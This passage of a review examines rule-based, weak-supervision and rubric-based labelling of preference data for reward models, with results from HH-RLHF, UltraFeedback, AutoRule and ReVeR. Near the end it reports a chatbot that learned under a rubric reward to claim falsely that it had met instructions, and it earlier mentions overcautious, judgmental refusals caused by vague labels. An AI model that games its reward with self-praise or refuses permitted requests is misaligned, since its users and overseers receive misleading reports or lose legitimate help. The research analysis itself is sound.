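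One likely reason is that several of the rules partly measure length. A longer text repeats more words, which lowers its lexical diversity, and is more likely to contain numbers. In one example from Hauptvogel and colleagues, a user asks how to access the dark web. The annotator preferred a two-sentence answer, but the label model chose the other answer with high confidence. That answer was longer, harder to read and less diverse in its vocabulary, and it matched some of the favoured patterns.

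The label model's confidence was generally far too high. In one run on HH-RLHF, it assigned at least 90% confidence to 67,176 of its 137,484 weak labels. If its confidence had been accurate, at least 69% of all the labels would have been correct, but only about 53% were. Treating related rules as independent evidence would produce this kind of overconfidence.

The counts of harmful words reverse between datasets, as the counts of obscenities do. In HH-RLHF, harmful words appeared 616 times in chosen responses and 779 times in rejected ones. In the two versions of UltraFeedback, they appeared more often in chosen responses (235 times against 200, and 317 against 238), possibly only because those responses were longer. The researchers left every word list out of the rules for UltraFeedback, partly because the words were rare, but a reward model trained on the same labels could still learn the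 pattern without anyone noticing.

### What the weak labels added

Hauptvogel and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback for testing. They kept the original labels on 1% to 10% of the data and replaced the rest with weak labels. They then trained reward models based on the language model DeBERTa V3, with and without the weak labels. To vary the quality of the weak labels, they kept only those above a certain confidence.

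MT-Bench was too small to divide in this way. The researchers trained on 898 of its pairs and had two open language models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, write responses to prompts from other datasets. This gave them about 24,200 new pairs to label with the rules.

The table compares F1 scores with the original labels only, with the best-performing selection of weak labels, and with every weak label.

| Dataset | Original labels | Original labels only | Best selection (weak labels added) | All weak labels |
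|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 (1,051) | 51.7 |
| | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 (2,432) | 52.2 |
| | 7,236 | 56.1 | 56.0 (988) | 51.6 |
| | 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 (956) | 52.1 |
| UltraFeedback, original scores | 968 | 58.1 | 60.8 (2,106) | 58.8 |
| | 2,419 | 61.3 | 63.4 (1,890) | 58.6 |
| | 4,838 | 64.3 | 64.7 (476) | 58.3 |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated | 1,146 | 65.1 | 68.3 (453) | 64.5 |
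| | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 (323) | 65.3 |
| | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 (692) | 65.6 |
| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.2 | 78.2 (16,622) | 76.0 |

On HH-RLHF, weak labels did not help a team with 5% or 10% of the human labels. With 1% or 2%, the best selection gained about one point, but even that gain is doubtful because the researchers tried nine selections at each size and picked the best by its score on the test set. At the 1% size, four of the nine scored below the baseline. The researchers had also chosen the rules using 10% of the human labels, which a team with only 1% would not have. Doubling the human labels from 7,236 to 14,472 raised the score by 3.4 points. At the $1.30 a pair that Banerjee and colleagues estimate, the extra labels would cost about $9,400.

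The gains on UltraFeedback are larger and more believable, since similar selections gave similar scores. With 5% of the original labels and the original scores, adding 1,890 weak labels raised F1 from 61.3 to 63.4. F1 was still above the baseline with about 5,500 weak labels, but below it with 21,242. The best selections contained at most about 4% of the available weak labels. Finding the right cutoff would require a validation set of properly labelled pairs, so Zhu and colleagues' objection applies here too.

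The MT-Bench results are the most encouraging but also the least certain. All 13 selections beat the baseline, by three points on average and seven at best. But the test set had only 386 pairs, so seven points is 27 pairs, and the scores varied between 72 and 78 with no clear relation to the number of weak labels. Hauptvogel and colleagues acknowledge this noise and warn that similar prompts and responses across a dataset could also make scores on its test pairs less reliable. Generating new pairs may still have helped by exposing the reward model to a wider range of text, which would be worth testing on a larger set.

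### What a noisy label is worth

A simple calculation explains much of this pattern. Suppose that the true label is +1 or −1, and that a weak label is right with probability $p$, with its errors falling at random. Averaged over many pairs, the weak labels point in the right direction with a strength of $2p-1$, the same quantity as $a_i$ in the three-rule calculation. Random noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. To match one clean label, a team therefore needs about

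$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

weak ones.

| Accuracy of the weak labels | Weak labels per clean label |
|---|---|
| 53.0% (HH-RLHF) | 280 |
| 56.6% (UltraFeedback, original scores) | 58 |
| 64.5% (UltraFeedback, recalculated) | 12 |
| 80% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 1.6 |

The accuracies in the first three rows are for the pairs whose labels the researchers had removed. At 53% accuracy, the 130,248 weak labels in the largest HH-RLHF run would be worth about 460 clean labels, which would cost about $600 to collect from people. Raising accuracy from 53% to 64.5% makes each label more than 20 times as valuable, so a team would usually do better to improve its rules than to label more pairs with them.

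*From Theory to Decision Rule* credits the factor $(2p-1)^2$ to earlier work by Natarajan and colleagues. It also derives a somewhat less favourable exchange rate from the amount of information in a label, with about 390 labels of 53% accuracy equal to one clean label. The information-based formula did well in an early test. *Who Said What* (2017) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from labels that were right only 20% of the time, where chance is 10%. The formula predicted that 60,000 of these labels would be worth about 1,148 clean ones, and the researchers needed about 1,000 clean labels to get similar results.

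The same factor appears in the theory of DPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, consider preference labels that flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$. For a simplified class of language models, they prove that the shortfall from the best possible model is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ the number of parameters. Keeping this bound constant as the labels get noisier takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, and $1-2\varepsilon$ is the same as $2p-1$.

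These exchange rates assume that training makes good use of noisy labels. Hauptvogel and colleagues describe simply combining the two kinds of label, without giving the weak ones less weight. In that case, each weak label brings only a fraction of the signal but all of the noise. Extending the calculation above, a mixture of $n$ clean and $m$ weak labels is worth roughly

$$\frac{\big(n+(2p-1)\,m\big)^2}{n+m}$$

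clean labels. For the largest HH-RLHF run, this comes to about 3,400, down from the 14,472 clean labels that the researchers started with. Random errors alone could therefore explain much of the damage on HH-RLHF. The formula also implies that a small batch of weak labels will help only if it is more than 75% accurate, which is a good argument for keeping only the most reliable ones.

Another option is to correct for the noise. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the usual DPO loss $L$ with

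$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{as labelled}}-\varepsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where the second term is the loss for the same pair with its label reversed. If labels flip at random, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels on average. The method needs an estimate of the flip rate, and it assumes that this rate is the same for every pair. Neither the length rule nor a tired annotator is likely to satisfy that assumption.

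### Why rule errors do more harm than random ones

The recalculated UltraFeedback scores are the clearest sign that random error is not the only problem. By the formula for mixtures, adding all 51,531 weak labels to 5,726 original ones should have raised the score slightly, to about what 7,400 original labels would give. Instead, the score fell from 71.6 to 65.6, about the same as with 1,146 original labels and no weak ones.

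With all the weak labels, the scores on HH-RLHF and both versions of UltraFeedback are within about two points of the label model's accuracy, however many original labels the researchers used. The reward models seem to have learned to reproduce the rules' choices. If a rule chooses the longer response when the shorter one is better, training on more pairs labelled by that rule will only reinforce the error.

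*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about human annotators whose condition affects their judgement. Neural networks can often tolerate many random errors, but ordinary training does not remove errors in a consistent direction. Human labels also contain such errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise is widespread in public preference datasets, whoever labelled them, and notes that ambiguous or complex prompts produce more disagreement. Even random errors can push a model towards a crude rule. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping HH-RLHF labels tied the reward models' scores more closely to length.

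*From Theory to Decision Rule* used medical images to compare training on an image-and-text model's labels with training on labels that had the same error rate but random mistakes. The model's labels gave an AUC 0.09 to 0.11 lower on tissue slides and 0.08 to 0.20 lower on skin images, but 0.03 to 0.04 higher on chest X-rays. For the X-rays, a crude judgement of "normal" or "abnormal" carried some information about all 15 possible findings. A preference label has only two values, so the tissue and skin results are probably the better guide to preference data. Using a larger network didn't help much, since six networks of very different sizes levelled off at similar scores on the tissue slides.

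The study recommends a simple test that takes 10 to 50 properly labelled examples. A team should add weak labels only if a model trained on clean labels alone scores below the weak labeller. The test was right in 39 of 42 settings, and it fits most of Hauptvogel and colleagues' results. In all ten settings on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the reward model trained without weak labels scored at least as well as the label model, and adding the full set of weak labels lowered its score in nine. On MT-Bench, however, weak labels appear to have helped, although a team following the test would not have added them. The test does not cover adding only a small, confident selection of weak labels, which may be much more accurate than the full set.

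### A small language model as the labeller

A team that wanted to label the remaining pairs cheaply could have used a baseline reward model instead of the rules. The HH-RLHF reward model, trained on 14,472 human labels, scored 59.5, while the rules were right on 53% of pairs.

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained OPT-125M, a very small language model, on part of HH-RLHF, used it to label the rest, and trained larger models on those labels with DPO. OPT-125M's labels matched the human ones on 60.6% of pairs. Yet the larger models did about as well as, or better than, models trained on the human labels, according to both a separate reward model and GPT-4.

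Tao and Li argue that this is partly because the human labels are poor. In one of their examples, a user asks which vegetables have the most health benefits. The annotator preferred a response that asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients, while OPT-125M chose one that suggested kale, broccoli and other vegetables. When OPT-125M and the annotators disagreed, the separate reward model agreed with the annotators more often, but it agreed with OPT-125M 44.3% of the time, which suggests that many of the disagreements were close calls.

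They also trained a model only on pairs where the small model had contradicted the annotators, so every label was the opposite of the human one. The reward model still scored its responses an average of 1.79 points higher than the untrained model's, compared with 2.61 points higher when they used all the weak labels. Before DPO, the procedure trains the model to imitate the responses marked as better, so much of the improvement may come from learning to write any reasonable reply. If so, the reward model's score is not very sensitive to whether the labels are right.

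Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, build on this work by using the small model's confidence. They replace its last layer with one that outputs a score and train it as a Bradley–Terry reward model. It then labels the remaining pairs, and each pair counts towards the larger model's training in proportion to

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s^+ - s^-) - 0.5\big)$$

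where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the response it prefers and the other one. The weight is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart.

After training on 10% of HH-RLHF, the small model matched 56.7% of human labels, close to the 56.1 that Hauptvogel and colleagues' reward model achieved with 7,236 human labels. After training on 30%, it matched 62% to 64%. At 62%, if the errors were random, about 17 of the model's weak labels would be worth one clean label, compared with 280 labels from the rules. A model trained on human choices can pick up features that nobody thought to write down, but people can't inspect those features as they could a list of rules.

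Selecting or weighting pairs by the small model's confidence also seems to help. Afzali and colleagues trained a larger model on only the 30% of pairs where the small model was most confident, then measured how often a separate reward model scored its responses above those it gave before preference training. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the figure was 67.7%, compared with 65.9% for all the weak labels and 64.4% for human labels. For one with 7 billion, the figures were 71.3%, 63.2% and 61.8%. Weighting all the pairs by confidence gave the highest figures, 69.9% for the 1.3-billion model and 75.2% for the 7-billion one.

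The claim that these labels are better than human ones needs more evidence. The comparison with human labels changes both who labels the pairs and which pairs are used, and human labels might also work better if limited to pairs with a clear winner. Most of the results come from single training runs, scored by a reward model or GPT-4 instead of people. The human baseline for the 1.3-billion-parameter model also varies, from 64.4% in one comparison to 71.5% in another that appears to use the same setup, and the second figure is higher than the confidence-weighted result. The study does support the more modest claim that a small model trained on some human labels is a better labeller for HH-RLHF than simple rules about the text.

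### Snorkel's reports

The most favourable reports on rules for preferences come from Snorkel AI, which sells the method. In the company's *How we built better GenAI with programmatic data development* (2023), two developers spent a day selecting training examples for RedPajama, an open chatbot, from two public collections of prompts with human-written responses. They used labelling functions to build a model that estimated each response's quality from features such as its length, how predictable its wording was and how closely it matched the prompt. The functions rated single responses, so this was not yet preference labelling.

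Some of the evidence is good. The company had its employees and an outside labelling firm compare human-written responses with ChatGPT's, without telling them which was which. The human responses won 37.8% of comparisons before the selection and 46.7% after it. As the developers raised the quality score required for inclusion, the projected win rate rose steadily from 33% to 53%, so the score tracked something that people valued. The win rate also improved within each source and nearly every type of task, so a change in the mix of examples can't explain all of the improvement.

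The effect on the chatbot was smaller. A version trained on the best 10,000 or so examples beat the original, trained on about 20,000, in roughly 56% of comparisons. Without a version trained on 10,000 random examples, or on the 10,000 longest, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the rules. Length is a plausible explanation, because Snorkel AI observed that many of the poor responses were too short.

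In January 2024, Tran reported using the quality model to label preferences. Snorkel AI's *Scaling human preferences in AI* (2024) describes the procedure. A language model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and the quality model ranked the responses to each prompt. Each preference pair combined the top response, labelled as preferred, with one of the other four, labelled as rejected. After DPO training on these pairs, the language model's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges the responses, rose from 77.8 to 85.2.

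Tran's slides give a score of 83.3 when the team used an existing reward model from the Open Assistant project instead of Snorkel's. Most of the improvement, 5.5 of the 7.4 points, was therefore possible without writing any labelling functions. The remaining 1.9 points correspond to about 15 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, which could easily be chance. The choice of rejected response mattered at least as much as the choice of reward model. Rejecting the lowest-ranked response scored 84.0, while rejecting one of the lower-ranked four at random scored 81.5.

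The company's best-known result used an off-the-shelf reward model, PairRM, instead of labelling functions to rank responses. That month, its 7-billion-parameter model took second place on AlpacaEval 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, behind GPT-4 Turbo. The team did no task-specific programmatic labelling (Snorkel AI, 2024). A week later, the company's article on scaling preferences cited the same result as a demonstration of its approach, immediately after discussing reward models built with its own software. The result supports using DPO on a model's own ranked responses, but it is not evidence for labelling preferences with rules.

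Tran also reports a project at a large telecoms company, where subject experts helped write rules for good customer-support responses that followed internal procedures. The F1 score for identifying such responses rose by 17 points and was higher than with ChatGPT alone. This project is closer to the method's original purpose than a general benchmark, since the experts knew requirements unavailable to an outside model. But the score measures how well a classifier recognised good responses, not whether a chatbot wrote better ones. The slides cite Snorkel AI's *First cohort of Snorkel GenAI customers sees gains up to 54 points* (2023), whose text doesn't describe the method or give the number of test cases for this project.

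Reports like these can show that a team built something quickly, that it worked well enough for a customer to continue with it, and which kinds of requirement people manage to write as rules. Without a control, such as the same experts spending the same hours labelling examples, they can't show that the rules caused the gain. Vendors also have a strong incentive to publish their successes and leave out failed projects.

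Snorkel AI still offers programmatic labelling. Its *User Guide for Snorkel Flow 25.9* and *User Guide for Snorkel Flow 26.1* list it first among the product's distinguishing features. The company's research has moved towards a different use of expertise, and by mid-2026 it described its work as helping AI laboratories by designing complex, realistic datasets with experts in each field. In November 2026, the company reported that training an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 1,105 professional tasks raised the model's success rate on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, from 31.9% to 40.7%.

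## Experiments with rules extracted or applied by language models

Language models can judge qualities that Hauptvogel and colleagues' counts and word lists missed, such as whether a response criticises the user for asking. Researchers first used language models to apply criteria that people had written. More recently, they have also used them to write the criteria, in plain English instead of code.

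*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system from OpenAI. Mu and colleagues point out that human labels can make a chatbot overcautious or judgmental if annotators lack precise instructions, and that a change of safety policy can mean costly relabelling. The team instead wrote simple statements about responses, called propositions, for example that the response criticises the user's request in judgmental language. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Hand-written rules use the propositions to rank responses as ideal, less good or unacceptable, depending on whether the chatbot should refuse firmly, refuse gently or comply. A linear model with fitted weights then turns 18 to 23 features, including the grader's probabilities, into a reward for training. The choice of grader mattered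 a great deal, and the prompts needed repeated revision.

### Reasons written after the label is known

In most later systems, a language model supplies the reasons as well. The researchers show it a preference pair, tell it which response won and ask why. The model can only guess why the annotator chose that response, though its answer may read like an annotator's rationale. The annotator who wrote "It gives actual figures" was reporting on their own decision, perhaps inaccurately. A model shown the same pair might mention the figures, the worked total, the more direct answer or the extra length, and the label is equally consistent with all four.

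Language models will also explain labels that are wrong. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed every label in a dataset, and GPT-4o still produced reasons for the reversed labels. One of their standard prompts tells the model that the annotators were looking for bad responses, whether or not they were, because this draws out a wider range of explanations. A plausible explanation is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing on other pairs, not evidence that the annotator had that reason or that the label is right.

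### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues instead start with labelled pairs and look for a short constitution, usually of five principles, with which a language model can reproduce as many of the labels as possible.

A language model first takes each labelled pair and generates principles of up to ten words, all beginning "Select the response that". This produces many near-duplicates, so the method groups principles with similar meanings and picks one at random from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every training pair, either choosing one of the two responses or marking the principle as not applicable. The method drops principles that are wrong at least as often as they are right, or that apply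 to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of right choices minus the number of wrong ones and keeps the top five.

Each principle is effectively a labelling function. The ranking uses the same quantity as the three-rule calculation, $a_i$, which is right votes minus wrong votes, divided by the number of pairs. Here the method measures $a_i$ against labels instead of inferring it from agreement. But the method has no label model. To label a new pair, a language model reads all five principles and makes a single decision, and nobody can see how it weighed them.

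The main test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. In each of six runs, GPT-4o derived a constitution from 65 pairs and labelled 65 others. The table shows how often its labels matched the annotators' majority choice, both with the original human labels and with all of them reversed.

| Human labels | GPT-4o without principles | GPT-4o with principles | GPT-4o without principles, answers reversed |
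|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% | 68.5% | 28.0% |
| Reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% | 72.3% |

On the original labels, the principles didn't help GPT-4o. Its labels already matched people's fairly often, and following a short list may have made it miss other differences. If errors were random, about five labels made without the principles would be as useful as one clean label, compared with about seven made with them.

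The rise from 27% to 66% on reversed labels is probably less impressive than it looks, because simply reversing GPT-4o's answers would have scored 72%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few unwelcome principles may lead a model to reverse its judgement even on pairs the principles don't cover. The constitution may therefore have conveyed little more than "choose the worse one". Even so, fine-tuning a small reward model on the same 65 pairs raised its score only from 35% to 38%, so principles were the faster way to change a judge's preferences.

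Tests with less familiar preferences are more informative. The researchers wrote 30 pairs with hidden rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. With a constitution derived from those pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 87% of the labels, against 38% without one. This shows that the method can find simple preferences, though the researchers tested it on the same pairs it had learned from. They repeated the test on 30 real choices by a group of people who liked one chatbot unusually well. With a constitution derived from those choices, GPT-4o matched 77% of them, against 58% without one and 50% with another group's constitution.

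In a larger test on HH-RLHF, GPT-4o mini wrote principles from 100 labels and used them to label 1,000 new pairs, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases it matched more human labels with the principles than without them. The harmlessness principles worked badly on the helpfulness pairs, presumably because refusing a harmful request is less helpful. A team would need to know whether to judge a pair on helpfulness or harmlessness before applying either set.

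When the researchers chose principles at random from the groups instead of testing them, the score on reversed labels fell from 66% to 41%. BabbleLabble's filters had a similarly large effect. Keeping duplicate principles raised the score on reversed labels to 70%, possibly because repetition helped GPT-4o follow principles that went against its default judgements.

The method can also reveal patterns nobody would endorse. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, selected those that might reflect bias, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The table gives each principle's accuracy, with its coverage in brackets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from website visitors, and PRISM covers conversations about values and controversial subjects.

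| The principle favours a response that … | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes on for too long | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| is shorter and better organised | 47% (99%) | 43% (96%) | 43% (95%) |
| uses a numbered list | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| puts staying neutral ahead of informing the user | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

Few people would say they chose a response because it was overly long. They may have wanted the detail that came with the length, or the better model may have happened to write more. Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles correlate with the labels but don't show what the annotators were thinking, and that very different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well. The neutrality principle reverses between Chatbot Arena and PRISM, so a rule that passes its test on one dataset may fail on another.

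### AutoRule

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, used extracted rules to train a chatbot. They gave DeepSeek-R1 256 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback and asked it to justify each label. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer. It then extracted rules from each of these chains separately, merged them and removed duplicates, which left 1% to 2% of the original number. One remaining rule is "Avoid assumptions when ambiguity exists; seek clarification for insufficient context." Unlike the hand-written rule against opening with a question, it specifies when asking is appropriate.

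During training, a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, read each new response and decided whether it satisfied each rule. With $K$ rules and verdicts $s_i$ of 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule reward was

$$r_{\text{rules}} = 10\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i\right) - 7.5$$

Wang and Xiong added this to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on UltraFeedback labels, and subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They also changed the question that Llama answered for each rule, so that it could say yes only if the response satisfied the rule and was concise.

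The training method, GRPO, takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for responses to the same prompt, and divides by the standard deviation. Wang and Xiong generated two responses per prompt, so by this formula only the order of the two totals matters. The −7.5 cancels out, and multiplying by ten means the rules determine the order more often when their score and the reward model's favour different responses. In effect, the rules and the reward model together label a preference pair at each step.

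The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled figure adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| GRPO, reward model only | 15.1 | 16.1 |
| GRPO, settings tuned to control length | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| AutoRule | 21.6 | 18.6 |
| AutoRule, rules taken from final justifications | 19.7 | 16.5 |
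| AutoRule without reward scaling or the demand for conciseness | 14.5 | 17.8 |
| AutoRule without one of the two | 16.5 | 21.6 |

AutoRule clearly beat the best baseline, 21.6 to 16.8, but the last two rows make it doubtful how much the extracted rules contributed. Neither of those variants beat the best baseline, and the one without both the demand for conciseness and the scaling did slightly worse than the reward model alone. (The paper's table describes the 16.5 variant as lacking the demand for conciseness, but its text describes a variant that lacks only the scaling.) Both variants had higher raw win rates than plain GRPO, so the rules may have encouraged longer answers until the demand for conciseness limited their length.

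The experiment lacks a control in which Llama answers one generic question, such as whether the response is good and concise, with the same scaling. If that control had also scored about 21, the 256 pairs and the rule extraction would have added nothing. Taking the rules from DeepSeek-R1's final justifications instead of its reasoning chains lowered the score by 1.9 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

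Wang and Xiong also tested Llama's consistency by asking it each question 100 times with random sampling. On average, 83.6% of its verdicts on UltraFeedback responses matched its more common answer, as did 82.5% on MT-Bench. These figures can make Llama seem more consistent than it was, because the more common answer always accounts for at least half the verdicts. If every question had an 83.6% majority, two verdicts on the same question would agree only 73% of the time. Training avoided this variation by always taking Llama's most probable answer, which makes a borderline verdict repeatable but no more reliable.

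The rules also overlapped heavily. Wang and Xiong extracted a second set from MT-Bench and compared the two sets on the same pairs. The most distinctive rule, about conciseness, still agreed with some rule in the other set 75.6% of the time, and the least distinctive did so 96.1% of the time. AutoRule weights all rules equally, so it counts a quality several times if several rules describe it in different words.

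There is some evidence that the rules made training more stable. On UltraFeedback prompts, the win rates of plain GRPO and a version with a length penalty fell during a second pass through the data, while AutoRule's held up. The version tuned to control length also held up, so brevity could explain this result as well.

### Keeping a rubric because it reproduces the label

AutoRule applies the same rules to every prompt. A rubric can instead list criteria for one prompt, which avoids penalising a condolence letter for having no figures. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) produced such rubrics on a large scale. A language model read each prompt with its preferred and rejected responses, then wrote hard rules for explicit requirements, such as a word limit, and principles for broader qualities, such as sound reasoning.

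The same language model then judged the pair of responses again using the rubric. The researchers kept the rubric only if this verdict matched the label. They used the remaining examples to train one model to write a rubric from the prompt alone and another to apply it. At the 8-billion-parameter size, the two models together averaged 70.1% accuracy across a range of preference benchmarks. The same model without this training, using rubrics it wrote itself, averaged 57.7%, and the best comparable reward model averaged 61.7%.

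Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, use a similar filter but change how the model writes the rubric. The model first describes each response separately on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, and must quote the text that supports each point. A second step condenses the differences between the responses into a few criteria. The researchers had found many of the rubrics in OpenRubrics redundant. Most had at least seven criteria, and deleting one to three at random before training lowered accuracy by no more than 0.42 percentage points.

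The filter removes rubrics that are incoherent or favour the wrong response, but a rubric may pass without having influenced the verdict. GPT-4o matched 73% of the AlpacaEval labels without being given any principles, so a rubric consisting only of "be good" would pass on roughly 73% of those pairs.

The other is that the model writes the rubric knowing which response won, and the rubric is then tested on the same pair. If the longer response won, the model can write "gives a thorough answer", apply it and reproduce the label. It can do the same with "gets to the point" on the next pair, where the shorter response won. In Findeis and colleagues' results on Chatbot Arena, the principle favouring concise responses was right on 43% of the pairs it covered. It would pass a same-pair test on each of those, but testing on other pairs would eliminate it. The principle favouring overly long responses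 would pass both tests, because a spurious criterion that runs through a whole dataset also reproduces held-out labels.

Many of the labels that the filter treats as correct didn't come from people. UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, and Liu, Xu and colleagues used existing reward models to rank the responses to their science and medical prompts. A rubric that reproduces those labels may partly describe the preferences of other models.

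Still, the filter doesn't have to produce rules about length. Liu, Yan and colleagues trained a rubric writer on 3,000 examples and gave its rubrics to an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with no further training. With these rubrics, the model scored 81.1% on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to detect reward models that are misled by style. Earlier rubric-based models, including one four times larger, scored 70% to 72%, and conventional reward models scored 45% to 54%. Asking for specific evidence may have led to rubrics about factual errors and missed instructions. The researchers call the differences they find the causal factors behind preferences, but they never changed one feature of a response to see whether the preference changed.

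### Writing the rubric before seeing the responses

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) points out another problem with comparing responses. If a user asks for an answer in Spanish and both responses are in Spanish, the comparison gives the model no reason to mention the language. A later response in English could then satisfy the whole rubric.

The ReVeR system writes criteria from the prompt alone. For its training data, ReVeR-Traces, a large language model reasoned about what the user wanted and how an answer might fail, then wrote a rubric. It scored each of the two responses without access to the other response or the label. A response earned 0 or 1 on each hard rule and up to 100 on each principle. The principles counted only when both responses satisfied the same number of hard rules.

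The judge could also write and run short programs. In one example, the user wanted the letter "p" to appear at least 15 times. A program counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other. An earlier model, Rubric-ARM, had the same criterion but could only read the text, and it preferred the response with 13. The judge ran programs in 58.9% of its judgments, mostly to check requirements that Hauptvogel and colleagues could have written as ordinary rules if they had known which prompts needed them.

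Liu and Wang used the preference label only at the end, to keep the examples where the preferred response scored higher. Of 41,388 pairs, 73.2% passed. In about three-quarters of the failures (some 8,200 pairs), the rejected response scored higher, and most of the others were ties. Some of the discarded rubrics were presumably bad, but in other cases the label may have been wrong.

Selecting rubrics by label can still introduce bias. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be long, rubrics that reward thoroughness will be kept more often than rubrics that reward brevity. But the model can't tailor a rubric to the winner of a single pair, so it is much less likely to produce a set of contradictory after-the-fact justifications.

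To check the criteria themselves, Liu and Wang compared them with rubrics that experts had written from the same prompts. The table shows accuracy on preference benchmarks and F1 scores, which combine the share of the experts' criteria that a rubric includes with the share of its own criteria that appear in the experts' rubric.

| Rubric writer | F1, chat prompts | F1, prompts with detailed instructions | Average preference accuracy |
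|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B (from OpenRubrics) | 22.8 | 32.2 | 63.9% |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 23.6 | 34.9 | 66.3% |
| ReVeR | 32.1 | 46.3 | 68.1% |
| ReVeR, trained further to match preferences | 27.0 | 38.1 | 69.1% |

ReVeR's criteria were closer to the experts' than those of models trained on comparisons. For the last row, Liu and Wang rewarded the rubric writer whenever its rubric put the preferred response first. Its accuracy on the preference labels rose by a point, but its agreement with experts fell sharply. A team that checked its rules only against preference labels would have seen only the improvement. Ties earned no reward, so the writer learned to replace yes-or-no requirements, such as "write entirely in Spanish", with generic, graded qualities, such as accuracy, that could separate almost any two responses.

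Spurious criteria can also appear once a rubric guides training. Liu and Wang used several reward models to train the same chatbot. Training with Rubric-ARM raised its raw score on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as judge, from 52.9 to 62.0. But its average score on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether responses follow instructions, fell from 77.0 to 73.8. The chatbot had learned to praise its own work, and 56 of its 541 IFEval responses ended by explicitly claiming to have met the requirements, compared with one before training. After training with ReVeR, it made at most two such claims, and its average IFEval score rose.

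### Testing whether a criterion matters

*ReVeR* uses labels to select the rubrics in its data. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a test that uses no human preference labels. They start with a criterion, such as "cite primary sources", and have a language model write prompts where it might matter. Various models then write 20 responses to each prompt.

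One judge scores how well each response meets the criterion, and a second judge, who isn't shown the criterion, scores its overall quality, both from 1 to 10. The researchers keep a prompt only if the responses that meet the criterion also get clearly higher quality scores than those that don't. This filter restores some of the context that a general rule loses. For example, citing sources should improve an answer about medicine but not a poem.

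A second check applies to each pair. If $\Delta_A$ is the gap between two responses on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ the gap in overall quality, the attribution ratio is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)}$$

If one response scores 4 points higher on citing sources and 3 points higher overall, the ratio is 1, so the criterion could account for the whole difference. If it scores 3 points higher on citing sources and 6 points higher overall, the ratio is 0.5, which suggests that something else makes the response better. The researchers discard pairs with a ratio below 0.6.

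An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on 20,000 of these pairs scored 68.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 66.5 after training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. The scores on creative writing were 74.5 and 59.0. The two datasets have different prompts and responses, and each result comes from one training run, so the gains may not be due to the checks.

The method's reliability also depends on the judge of overall quality. DeepSeek-V3.2 served as both judges, with different prompts. If its scores favour long answers, a criterion that rewards length will pass with a misleadingly good attribution ratio. Human labels still influenced the general criteria, which came from HelpSteer3's preference pairs. The criteria for the legal version came from Chinese statutes rather than from anyone's preferences.

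### Fixed rules applied to a model's observations

When a language model writes and applies the criteria, nobody can trace how it reached a verdict, so part of the appeal of rules is lost. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, published in October 2026, restores some of this traceability with a method called Symbolic Preference Labeling. The language model only describes the prompt and the responses, and fixed rules determine the verdict from those descriptions.

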